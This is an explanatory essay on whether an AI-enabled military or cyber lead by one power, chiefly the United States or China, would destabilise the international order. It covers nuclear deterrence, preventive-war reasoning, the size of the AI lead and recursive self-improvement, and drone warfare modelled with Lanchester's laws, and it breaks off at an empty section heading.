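# AI-enabled military or cyber dominance by one power: whether it would destabilise the international order, and what would show it coming

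## What dominance, stability and international order mean

AI-enabled dominance is a hypothetical position in which one actor, usually a state, is so far ahead of its rivals in artificial intelligence (AI) that it can overpower them. It could do this with better weapons, cyberattacks, or factories that produce arms faster than anyone else's. Most writers have the United States and China in mind. Much of the debate concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) treats that claim as the assumption on which the whole case for racing to build superintelligence depends.

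Sceptics reply that nuclear weapons would still protect a state that had fallen behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon thinks a nuclear power could thwart attempts to disarm it, using countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. How far the two camps disagree depends on what dominance means, because a state could be unbeatable in every conventional war and still be unable to disarm a nuclear-armed rival.

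### Degrees of dominance

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. When two rivals both have this capability, neither launches a large nuclear attack because each expects to be devastated in return. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) dates its restraining effect on the great powers to the late 1950s. A counterforce strike is an attempt to avoid retaliation by attacking the other side's nuclear forces instead of its cities. As Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, it has to destroy almost all the missile silos, mobile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines, because the victim can fire whatever survives.

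*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sorts the weapons that an AI lead might produce by whether rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Subnuclear dominance is superiority that lets a state overpower its rivals but leaves their nuclear deterrent intact. The paper's examples are a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's critical infrastructure in a single attack, devices that burn out electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones. A strategic monopoly is superiority so complete that rivals' nuclear weapons no longer protect them. It might come from sensors that make the ocean "transparent" and expose submarines, a way to pinpoint every mobile launcher, or a missile defence that stops any retaliatory strike. Nobody has built any of these, and the lists are informed guesses about what superintelligence might invent.

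Decisive strategic advantage is a larger idea than either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), as *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, take a more exact definition from forthcoming work by Coates: an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it can "secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely. So the advantage has to cover trade, diplomacy and influence as well as war, it has to hold against all rivals, and it has to last. (Katzke and Futerman write of a "decisive military advantage", which is narrower.)

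A strategic monopoly that lasts six months before rivals recover is therefore not a decisive strategic advantage. But the leader might be able to make its monopoly permanent in that time. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports that believers in AI dominance expect the leader to use its temporary edge to shut down every other AI programme, by threat or by attack, after which nobody could catch up. Coates concludes that the technical conditions for a decisive strategic advantage are so demanding that sole possession of powerful AI would probably not confer one.

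### Strategic stability

Strategic stability means that no side gains by striking first in a crisis (crisis stability) or by racing to build arms (arms-race stability). Officials often use the phrase more loosely. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, cites the American arms negotiator Edward Warner, who found people using it for the absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers, and even for peaceful and harmonious relations generally. Acton wants a narrow definition because people arguing about missile defence or precision weapons otherwise mean different things by stability.

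The reasoning behind crisis stability comes from Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). If each side's weapons can destroy the other's, each benefits from firing first, and both know it. One may then attack only because it fears that the other is about to. Acton treats arms-race instability as the same fear working over a longer period. A frightened state can raise the alert level of its forces within hours and move existing weapons within months. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did the latter when he sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly because he had learned that the Americans had examined a plan for a first strike. Over years, a state can build more warheads, or put them on trucks and submarines, where they are harder to hit.

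Making retaliatory forces hard to destroy reduces the incentive to strike first. In the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* of June 1990 (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library copy), the two superpowers agreed to remove incentives for a first strike and to give priority to "highly survivable systems". Katzke and Futerman call this the only formal agreement on strategic stability to date. China was not a party to it, and Acton found that much of the Chinese literature doubted whether the classic concept of strategic stability could apply directly to two powers as unequal as China and the United States then were.

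Acton argues that an account of stability should also include non-nuclear weapons that could destroy an opponent's nuclear forces or its ability to operate them. That criterion covers most of what people fear from military AI. His definition also includes incentives that a state only perceives, since a planner who wrongly thinks his missiles are vulnerable has the same reason to fire early as one who is right.

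### International order, and who might dominate it

An international order is the distribution of power among states, together with the rules and alliances that rest on it. A security guarantee depends on the guarantor having the forces to honour it, and an arms treaty holds partly because each party could answer a breach. If power shifts far enough, these promises lose their backing even though they remain in writing. Scholars of international relations call the present system anarchic, meaning only that no authority stands above the states. Rendall and colleagues write that a state that won a decisive advantage through superintelligence could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy".

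Order and strategic stability can change independently. The Cold War order survived several crises in which one side or the other might have fired first. A great power could also slide into dependence on a rival without anyone having had a reason to fire. Destabilising the order therefore means either weakening strategic stability or shifting power so far that states stop relying on the existing rules and alliances and start to contest or abandon them. Whether a hierarchy would be calm once in place is a separate question, on which history offers some evidence.

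The dominant actor can be a coalition of states. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has called for a coalition of democracies to seek "robust military superiority" through AI. Such a coalition dominates only while its members share the technology and act together, and a member that leaves may take part of the advantage with it.

A company is a less obvious candidate for dominance, since it has no army. Its power over a state would come from the state's reliance on it, because a military that plans and fights with one company's models needs that company to remain willing and able to run them. Patell and Guest concede that companies seem to have the strongest motive and ability to build powerful AI in the United States, but they still expect governments to be the ones threatening other countries. Governments can buy what the companies make and may form closer ties with them.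 Rivals may also see no difference between the two. Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo system reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, to American state power at large. A state can therefore look dominant to its rivals because of systems it neither owns nor commands.

### Three invented cases

Suppose that state A can switch off state B's power grid whenever it likes but cannot find B's missile submarines. A has at least one strong instrument of subnuclear dominance, though full subnuclear dominance would mean winning by the other non-nuclear means as well. B can still threaten nuclear retaliation over anything it values enough to risk destruction for, but that threat is hard to believe in smaller disputes. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called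 nuclear deterrence a key check on technologically superior states but said that it "definitely doesn't end the possibility of coercion". The case would change if the blackout also cut the radio links to B's submarines, because A would then have attacked B's ability to operate its nuclear deterrent, even if it hadn't sunk any submarines.

If A can truly disarm B, it has a strategic monopoly with respect to B. But if B has 300 warheads and A's strike is 95 per cent effective, 15 warheads survive, enough to destroy several of A's cities. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani hold that such a strike would leave the geopolitical stakes unchanged. Patell and Guest's test is whether A can reduce the harm it expects to suffer below the level it finds unacceptable. Even a perfect strike on B would not give A a decisive strategic advantage if a third nuclear power could still refuse A's demands, or if B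 could rebuild within a few years.

In the last case, A outproduces B ten to one but has not attacked anyone. A can still be dominant, because dominance is an ability, even if its owner never uses it. Whether A is dominant depends on what its factories make. If they have already given A ten times as many drones, ships and missiles as B, of equal quality, A probably has subnuclear dominance. If they make cars and computers, A has only the industrial base for it, and B has some time to respond while A converts its plants. B has submarines at sea in either case, so A does not have a strategic monopoly.

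A might gain a military advantage later. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, expects a large AI lead to become an economic and industrial advantage and "eventually" a military one. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's article, which AI Frontiers also published, by around the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by an order of magnitude, and a counterforce strike could become a realistic option for the leader. Even before then, B's allies can see A's industrial lead and begin to doubt the value of B's protection, so A may already be unsettling the international order while strategic stability is unaffected.

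### The argument in four premises

The claim that AI-enabled dominance would destabilise the international order has this form:

1. One actor gains a large lead in AI.
2. It turns the lead into usable force before its rivals catch up.
3. That force overcomes nuclear deterrence or bypasses it.
4. Rivals foresee this and act, or the leader exploits its advantage. Either way, the order loses its stability.

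Amadori and colleagues found much the same chain of reasoning among adherents of what they call the dominance doctrine. These adherents expect automated AI research to make a small lead insurmountable, and they expect that lead to produce new weapons that neutralise all opponents. Premise 1 depends on the size of the gap. In the version of the essay that IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) published, Delaney writes that there is no fixed threshold at which AI becomes superintelligent and its owner supreme. China is unlikely to lose its standing if its systems always remain nearly as good as American ones, even if the Americans reach every milestone a week earlier.

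Premise 2 is about speed. Katzke and Futerman think a decisive military advantage would require an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in capability. If AI spreads through economies gradually, as the machinery of the Industrial Revolution did, other states can build their own and keep rough parity, or can interfere while there is still time. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues add that even a brilliant design must be procured and produced before soldiers can use it.

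The word "bypasses" in premise 3 makes the argument apply more widely than it might seem to. The leader needs a strategic monopoly to overcome deterrence, but subnuclear dominance may be enough to bypass it, because the leader can take what it wants in steps, none of them worth a nuclear war to the victim. Experts are split on whether AI could overcome deterrence. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, debate whether human-level AI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) lists breakthroughs that prevent a response to attack as one of four ways in which American deterrence could fail. The timescales are worrying. Work on the first Columbia-class missile submarine formally began in 2020, the builders are due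 to finish it in 2031, and the class is to serve until late in the century. A rival whose research had sped up tenfold would have a long time to look for the class's weaknesses. However, the same text holds that constant innovation could probably always preserve some means of retaliation.

### Possession and anticipation

Premise 4 covers two kinds of destabilisation. Destabilisation by possession happens when the leader exploits an advantage it has, so it depends on premises 1 to 3. Destabilisation by anticipation depends instead on what rivals believe. If they expect the leader to become dominant, they may attack, sabotage or rearm beforehand, which damages the order even if the leader would never have become dominant.

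Patell and Guest model the choice. State A is on its way to a decisive strategic advantage, and state B must decide whether to start a preventive war, one begun now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. War would cost B an amount *c*. If B waits and A later uses its advantage to subjugate it, B loses *V*, which is more than *c*. If B puts the probability of that outcome at *p*, waiting costs it *pV* on average. B holds back only as long as

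*p* ≤ *c* / *V*

If subjugation would be ten times as bad for B as the war, B fights once *p* is above 10 per cent. In the model, A is certain to become dominant, and *p* is the chance that a well-meaning A turns aggressive by then. Patell and Guest think real governments would also doubt whether such an advantage is possible and whether A is on course for it. B's calculation depends only on the overall chance of subjugation, so *p* can include these doubts too. If B gives even odds on each of them, and even odds that A would then turn on it, *p* is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, and B attacks whether or not the advantage is in fact possible.

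*p* would probably have to be far higher than this before anyone started a war, partly because *c* might be nearly as large as *V* between nuclear powers. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something seemingly harmless, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, at least for now. They add that states might take the risk if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly.

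War is also the most damaging response. A less damaging measure that would reduce the danger is worth taking at a lower *p*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect nuclear powers that fear for their forces to move towards hair-trigger alert and to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. Acton's list of nuclear alerts includes a partial precedent. In November 1983, the Soviet Union may have put some of its nuclear forces on alert during the NATO exercise Able Archer-83.

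Mistaken beliefs are likely with AI because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, nobody can count it the way they count planes or missiles. OpenAI similarly writes in a paper on international security that AI's future characteristics are unclear enough to allow "radically different, and often incompatible, visions" of what lies ahead. Katzke and Futerman note that prominent Americans who call for military superiority through AI give China and Russia clear reason to worry, whatever the technology turns out to do. Hendrycks and colleagues base a system of deterrence on such fears, in which each power threatens to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance.

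Proof that a deterrent is safe is therefore not enough to keep the peace. If American scientists showed beyond doubt that submarines will stay hidden, they would remove one way that possessing dominance could destabilise the international order, but the proof would reassure China's planners only if they believed it. Conversely, if no rival noticed a real lead, rivals would have nothing to anticipate and would discover the leader's advantage only when the leader used it. Katzke and Futerman think such secrecy is probably impossible because superintelligence would require such a large project.

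## How large an AI lead could become, and how long it could last

The AI leads measured so far amount to months. People who expect one power to dominate think a lead of a few months could be enough, because AI now does part of the work of AI research. A better model helps its makers find better training methods, which give them a still better model. Whoever is ahead when this feedback loop becomes strong will speed up first, and may be far ahead by the time a rival does the same.

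### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose A is four months ahead of B when it builds a model good enough to speed up its research tenfold. B, still working at the old pace, needs four months to build a model as good. In that time, A makes as much progress as it would have made in 40 months at the old pace. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 40 months of progress would add about 47 points. By comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, are 32 points apart.

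The gap stops growing once B works at the new pace too. If the original lead is *L* months, the leader's pace rises by a factor of *k*, and the rival takes *d* months to match that pace, the gap in months of earlier progress is

*L* + (*k* − 1)*d*

| Leader's new pace (*k*) | Months until the rival matches it (*d*) | Gap, in months of earlier progress | Time B then needs to reach A's current level |
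|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4 | 40 | 4 months |
| 10 times | 2 | 22 | 2.2 months |
| 10 times | 1 | 13 | 1.3 months |
| 10 times | 0 | 4 | 12 days |
| 2 times | 4 | 8 | 4 months |

In the first row, B is still only four months behind A, although the gap in ability has become enormous. Four months after A's models become able to invent something, B's will be able to invent it too. If a new weapon takes a year to build, B will have the design well before A finishes building its first one. A therefore gains most from inventions it can use almost at once, or from using its few months' lead to stop B from catching up at all.

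If B speeds up at the same moment as A, A's lead shrinks to 12 days, less than it was before either accelerated. If A's pace only doubles, its lead reaches eight months, close to the current gap between American and Chinese models.

### The gap between the United States and China

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

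Another comparison is with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough chips can run them. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page has since reported longer lags on particular skills: about seven months on a test of spatial reasoning about furniture assembly (September 2026) and six to seven months on cyber tasks (October 2026). As long as companies keep publishing such models, no state with enough chips has to fall further behind than these lags.

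The length of the US lead over China in months depends on how it is measured. Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot, China, April 2026) scores 151.6 on Epoch's index, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025, 150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025, 153.5). Kimi was five months behind counting from Gemini's release, and more than eight counting from GPT-5's. The newsletter writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth curve to each side's models, because releases come in jumps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same week as Kimi, scores nearly 8 points more, which is between six and seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch's margins of error for Kimi and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap, so "about half a year" is as precise as the evidence allows.

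The lead sounds much smaller in Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one (Caixin Global, 2026). But a percentage gap in test scores is a poor guide to how long a lead is in time. GPT-4 scores only 20 per cent less than GPT-5.5 on Epoch's index, although three years of rapid progress separate them.

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but companies use their best models internally before releasing them. The software developer Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI's daily spending on AI for its median researcher climbed steeply from late July 2026, to roughly 600 dollars by the end of August. His best guess is that staff had gained access to GPT-6 Astra, which the company released some weeks later. The true American lead may therefore be some weeks longer than the lead measured on public models.

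The gap in compute (computing power) looks much wider. Epoch's estimates imply that OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, and that xAI used over 30 times as much for Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. Epoch labels all of these estimates speculative except the one for Kimi K2.5. Private AI investment in the United States was 23 times that in China, though The Next Web (2026) cautions that the gap may be smaller than this ratio suggests, partly because it excludes state funding.

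Yet Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months later. One reason is that followers need less compute than pioneers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the compute required for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, or to a tenth by one count. Over six months, that would explain a factor of two or three. The rest of the elevenfold difference in compute must come from errors in the estimates, unusually good engineering, or copying. Whatever the mix of causes, a large advantage in chips has so far produced only a modest one in models.

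### How strong the feedback loop is

AI companies use AI heavily in their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues, reports that the company's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. In September, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make that assessment and found no sustained twofold acceleration.

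Code, spending and shares of work measure activity, which can rise a great deal without research going much faster. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask when the loop would become self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added more researchers or chips. They multiply three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows
- how much effective research effort grows when AI gets better
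- how much better AI gets when its algorithms become more efficient.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three quantities is greater than one. With AI capability measured by the ECI, the first quantity is estimated at about 1 and the third at about 6.5. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

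Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent per point. Their estimate starts from February 2025, when studies had not found a clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Anthropic's models have since gained 16 points, and its staff said in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive. Compounding 9 per cent over 16 points gives that fourfold gain. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and they call the calculation very rough.

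But this is an average over about a year and a half, and each new point probably has a larger effect than the last. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a July note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier AI, two of the paper's authors wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

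A lead can also widen without a self-sustaining loop, as long as the leader moves faster than its rival for a period. But it is doubtful whether the leader's pace could rise by anything like a factor of ten. One obstacle is that AI agents may do only the easy research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest, and notes that many observers see AI picking only the low-hanging fruit. The Decoder describes a METR experiment on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, with each further one per cent taking roughly 16 hours of human work. METR gave six AI models up to 10,000 dollars each to improve on a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions. The record was hard to improve because it was already highly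 optimised, but a leader at the frontier starts from a similar position.

The need to run experiments is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Ten times as many good ideas won't bring ten times the progress if researchers must wait for chips to test them. Some improvements also have a limit. A program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the research until another part limits overall progress.

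Acceleration may also be confined to tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics. A country could then pull far ahead in algorithm design while making ordinary progress in messier work such as running a supply chain or planning a military campaign.

Forecasters share these doubts. When METR surveyed them in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute (chips and algorithms combined) would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, gave 8 per cent. Both estimates predate the surge in AI use at the companies and might be higher today. Jack Clark of Anthropic said in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Even that would not guarantee a tenfold pace, because the successor would still need chips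 for its experiments.

### What shortens a lead and what lengthens it

In the formula, the rival's delay *d* matters as much as the leader's acceleration, and a rival can shorten it in several ways. It can steal the leader's model weights, the parameters that make up a trained model. Katzke and Futerman think this could close a gap quickly and at little cost, and that perfect security is impossible; even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who believe espionage would make any advantage short-lived. Distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers, requires only a customer's access. Published papers and open-weight models also spread methods for free.

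How much a rival can do with what it has copied depends largely on its supply of chips. Suppose B steals A's research model after one month but has too few chips to run many copies, so its pace rises threefold instead of tenfold. Three months later the gap is equal to 34 months of progress at the earlier pace, compared with 40 if B had stolen nothing. Stolen methods may also be less useful to a country with few chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones, at about 2.5 times a year compared with 1.5. In an extreme version of their model, better algorithms stop helping altogether once they get ahead of the compute available for training.

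For this reason, the supply of advanced chips could probably do more than anything else to lengthen an American lead. The United States restricts chip exports to China, but smuggling weakens the restrictions. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has also repeatedly loosened the rules, allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Opposition at home can also slow the leader. In the first three months of 2026, American developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects after local protests. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. If so, controlling chips would delay rivals but not stop them.

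The leader can also keep its best models to itself. Rivals cannot distil a model they cannot query, and if they see no results they may not know which line of research to copy. But secrecy can also slow the leader's own research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* models several organisations that share improvements, and finds that the whole field can become self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. A leader that cuts itself off could therefore lose some of the acceleration that was supposed to widen its lead. Katzke and Futerman add that extreme security measures may drive away talented researchers. That would be a particular problem for the United States, where the number of AI scholars moving in has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, according to Stanford figures reported by The Next Web.

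### A sudden leap or gradual diffusion

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage only if it both produced a sudden leap in military capability and undermined existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones. Because advantage is relative, the system would have to outmatch the best AI that rivals have by then, and any plausible coalition of those rivals.

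They think a leader is less likely to pull away slowly, since rivals would have time to respond. They draw on research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on general-purpose technologies such as electricity to consider what happens if AI spreads gradually. This research suggests that a state can stay competitive without being at the technological frontier. A state might then gain more from using AI throughout its economy than from inventing it.

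Everything measured up to late 2026 looks more like gradual diffusion than a leap. This is less reassuring than it seems, because in the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a research system can become self-amplifying before anyone can see it accelerate. Diffusion also depends on followers being able to obtain what they need, so a leader that controlled most of the world's advanced chips might still pull away slowly if its rivals did not act in time.

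### Inventing first and fielding first

Even states that have access to an innovation often fail to adopt it. Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) sets out adoption-capacity theory, which holds that adoption depends on how much money an innovation requires and how much a military must change its organisation to use it. Expensive innovations that fit existing forces tend to favour rich powers that already lead. Those that demand new training, doctrine and career paths spread more slowly, and may favour a newcomer that has fewer old habits to give up. Britain commissioned the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the Royal Navy largely used carriers to support its battleships. In 1941 Japan massed six carriers to attack Pearl Harbor.

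Training a frontier model is expensive, but a follower can download an open-weight one and pay only for the chips to run it. For many states, organisation is therefore the greater obstacle. A military has to connect models to its classified data, rewrite its procedures and persuade commanders to rely on the results. Businesses face fewer of these problems and have still moved slowly. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had had no impact on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

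The country with the second-best models could therefore have the armed forces that use AI best. A superintelligent system might help a military reorganise faster, though officers would still have to accept its advice. How much a six-month lead matters also depends on who is using the model. A small cyber unit might put a new model to work within days, but an air force could spend years retraining its crews, and by then its rival would have the same model or a better one.

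## What AI-driven weapons change on the battlefield

An AI lead becomes military dominance only if it changes who wins wars. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Zachary Burdette and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, examine what AI does to four contests in warfare: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. RAND calls this a "preliminary assessment". It is mostly a forecast, and the wars in Ukraine and Iran have so far tested it only partly.

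### Quantity against quality

AI weakens the case for buying small numbers of very capable weapons, as the United States has done for decades. An aircraft that flies itself needs no cockpit, ejection seat or life support, and its owner can store it for years, much like a missile, because there is no pilot to keep in training. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, a news account of a RAND study, gives an estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. RAND found that the side with more aircraft could now also be the side that spends less.

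The finding relies on Lanchester's square law, a model of combat from the First World War. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives it from the assumption that each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. If there are *R* red units that each destroy *r* green ones per hour, and *G* green units that each destroy *g* red ones, then

d*R*/d*t* = −*gG* and d*G*/d*t* = −*rR*

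Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *rR*² − *gG*² stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, red's numbers can never reach zero, so red wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units. The number is squared because a larger force both fires more shots and takes longer to destroy. In MacKay's example, red has twice as many units, but each green unit is three times as effective. Red's strength is 4 to green's 3, and red wins with half its force intact.

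Suppose 100 costly aircraft meet 950 cheap drones. The drones outnumber the aircraft 9.5 to 1, and 9.5 squared is about 90, so each aircraft must be about 90 times as effective as a drone to make the fight even. RAND's own example is more favourable to the expensive side: 300 jets face 950 drones, and each jet is nine times as effective as a drone. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. The drones win with about 300 left, even though they lose more than two drones for every jet they shoot down.

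RAND's benchmark for quality is Germany's Me 262 jet, which in 1945 was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. Three Mustangs for every jet would have been enough to cancel that advantage. RAND thinks nine to one is probably about the best any side can do against a sophisticated opponent. On equal budgets, aircraft that cost 4.7 times as much as the opponent's would have to be 22 times as effective to match them, well above that limit. But a comparison of two wartime fighters is weak evidence about what a far more capable AI could design.

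### Where the square law fails

The law assumes that every unit can find and hit any enemy unit, and does so at a constant rate until one side is gone. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes that the law also treats the battle as isolated from the rest of the war, with no reinforcements.

When gunners fire into an area without seeing their targets, a larger enemy force loses more units to the same shells because it offers more targets. This cancels part of the benefit of numbers. Strength is then effectiveness times the number of units, and the number of units isn't squared. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019), a study of the Battle of Kursk, associates this linear law with artillery and with series of duels, and the square law with forces that can aim or concentrate their fire. Under the linear law, a slightly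 larger army can't easily make up for a lack of skill, according to *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021).

RAND's result reverses under the linear law, where the 300 jets have a strength of 2,700 against the drones' 950 and win easily. A drone cannot aim at a stealth aircraft it cannot detect, so a power with better stealth and sensors could make its rival's numbers count for much less than the square law implies.

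The range of the defenders' weapons also matters. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulates one drone swarm attacking another. When the defenders' weapons fall short of a critical range, the attacking swarm fights as if it were 10 to 100 times larger. These figures apply only to the simulated scenario, but such a threshold could decide a battle before the number of drones had any effect.

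The side with few aircraft can run out of missiles. If each of the 100 aircraft carries eight missiles and every missile hits, 150 of the 950 drones will still be flying, however good the aircraft are. Jamming hurts the drones. Paul Scharre reported in a September 2024 talk, *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, that human pilots still flew most of the drones in Ukraine by remote control, which made them completely dependent on a communications link. If jamming disabled two-thirds of the 950, each costly aircraft would need to be only ten times as effective as a drone instead of 90 times. In a long war, the number of drones on the first day matters less than how fast each side can replace its losses, which depends on industrial output.

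### Cheap drones in Ukraine and Iran

Ukraine now makes four million drones a year. Scharre (2026) writes that drones have replaced artillery as the cause of most Russian casualties, and that their constant presence overhead makes it hard for either army to mass its forces. At sea, Ukraine used drone boats and anti-ship missiles to sink 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet in two years. A drone boat costs about $300,000 and can cripple a warship worth hundreds of millions. On land, a commercial drone with a $500 payload can disable a $5 million tank, according to Foreign Policy's *How to Adapt in an Era of Algorithm Warfare* (2026).

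AI has played a small part in Ukraine's drone warfare, much of it in response to jamming. Many Ukrainian drones can fly the last several hundred metres to the target on their own if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Some long-range drones, which can travel up to 600 miles, navigate without GPS by comparing camera images with stored satellite images. Scharre expects such drones to spread far beyond Ukraine and later ones to search wide areas and choose targets without a pilot.

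Neither Russia nor Ukraine has won a lasting advantage from drones. A report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, attributes this to a fast cycle of invention and imitation (CNAS 2024). Ukraine's improvised attack drones used many commercial parts, so Russia soon had its own versions. Ukraine could not fully match Russia's military drones because they depended on technology made specifically for armed forces.

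Ukraine may also suit cheap drones unusually well. An article on airpower in Foreign Affairs says that neither side controls the air, and that both lost so many tanks and elite troops early on that they now advance with small groups of infantry through minefields. Short-range quadcopters do well in those conditions. The Hoover Institution draws on older history to warn against overrating new weapons. Engineers responded to the cannon with a new kind of fortress, the *trace italienne*, and infantry responded to the machine gun by spreading out.

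The war with Iran is a useful comparison because the United States did control the air. Scharre's *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) reports over 13,000 American strikes in 39 days, from 28 February to 8 April 2026. Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. It destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, hit several radars and killed seven American service members. When Scharre wrote, the Iranian regime was still in power and still had a grip on the Strait of Hormuz.

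Missiles did much of the damage Scharre describes, though he treats the war as evidence that cheap drones are effective. They destroyed an E-3 early-warning plane worth 300 million dollars, leaving the United States with 15, and struck five refuelling aircraft. The drones' clearest effect was to make defence expensive. The United States, Israel and the Gulf states shot down 1,700 Iranian ballistic missiles and drones. A Patriot interceptor costs about 4 million dollars, while an Iranian Shahed drone costs 35,000, or as little as 7,000 by some recent estimates. The United States used about half of its Patriots and 50 to 80 per cent of its interceptors for THAAD, another missile-defence system. Replacing them will take years, during which American forces in Asia and Europe will also be more vulnerable.

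Cheaper interceptors could make the drone's cost advantage less secure than the Patriot comparison suggests, if the defender can make enough of them. The United States already has the Merops, which costs around 15,000 dollars. A defender using it would spend less than the attacker against a 35,000-dollar Shahed, but about twice as much against a 7,000-dollar one.

### Hiding against finding

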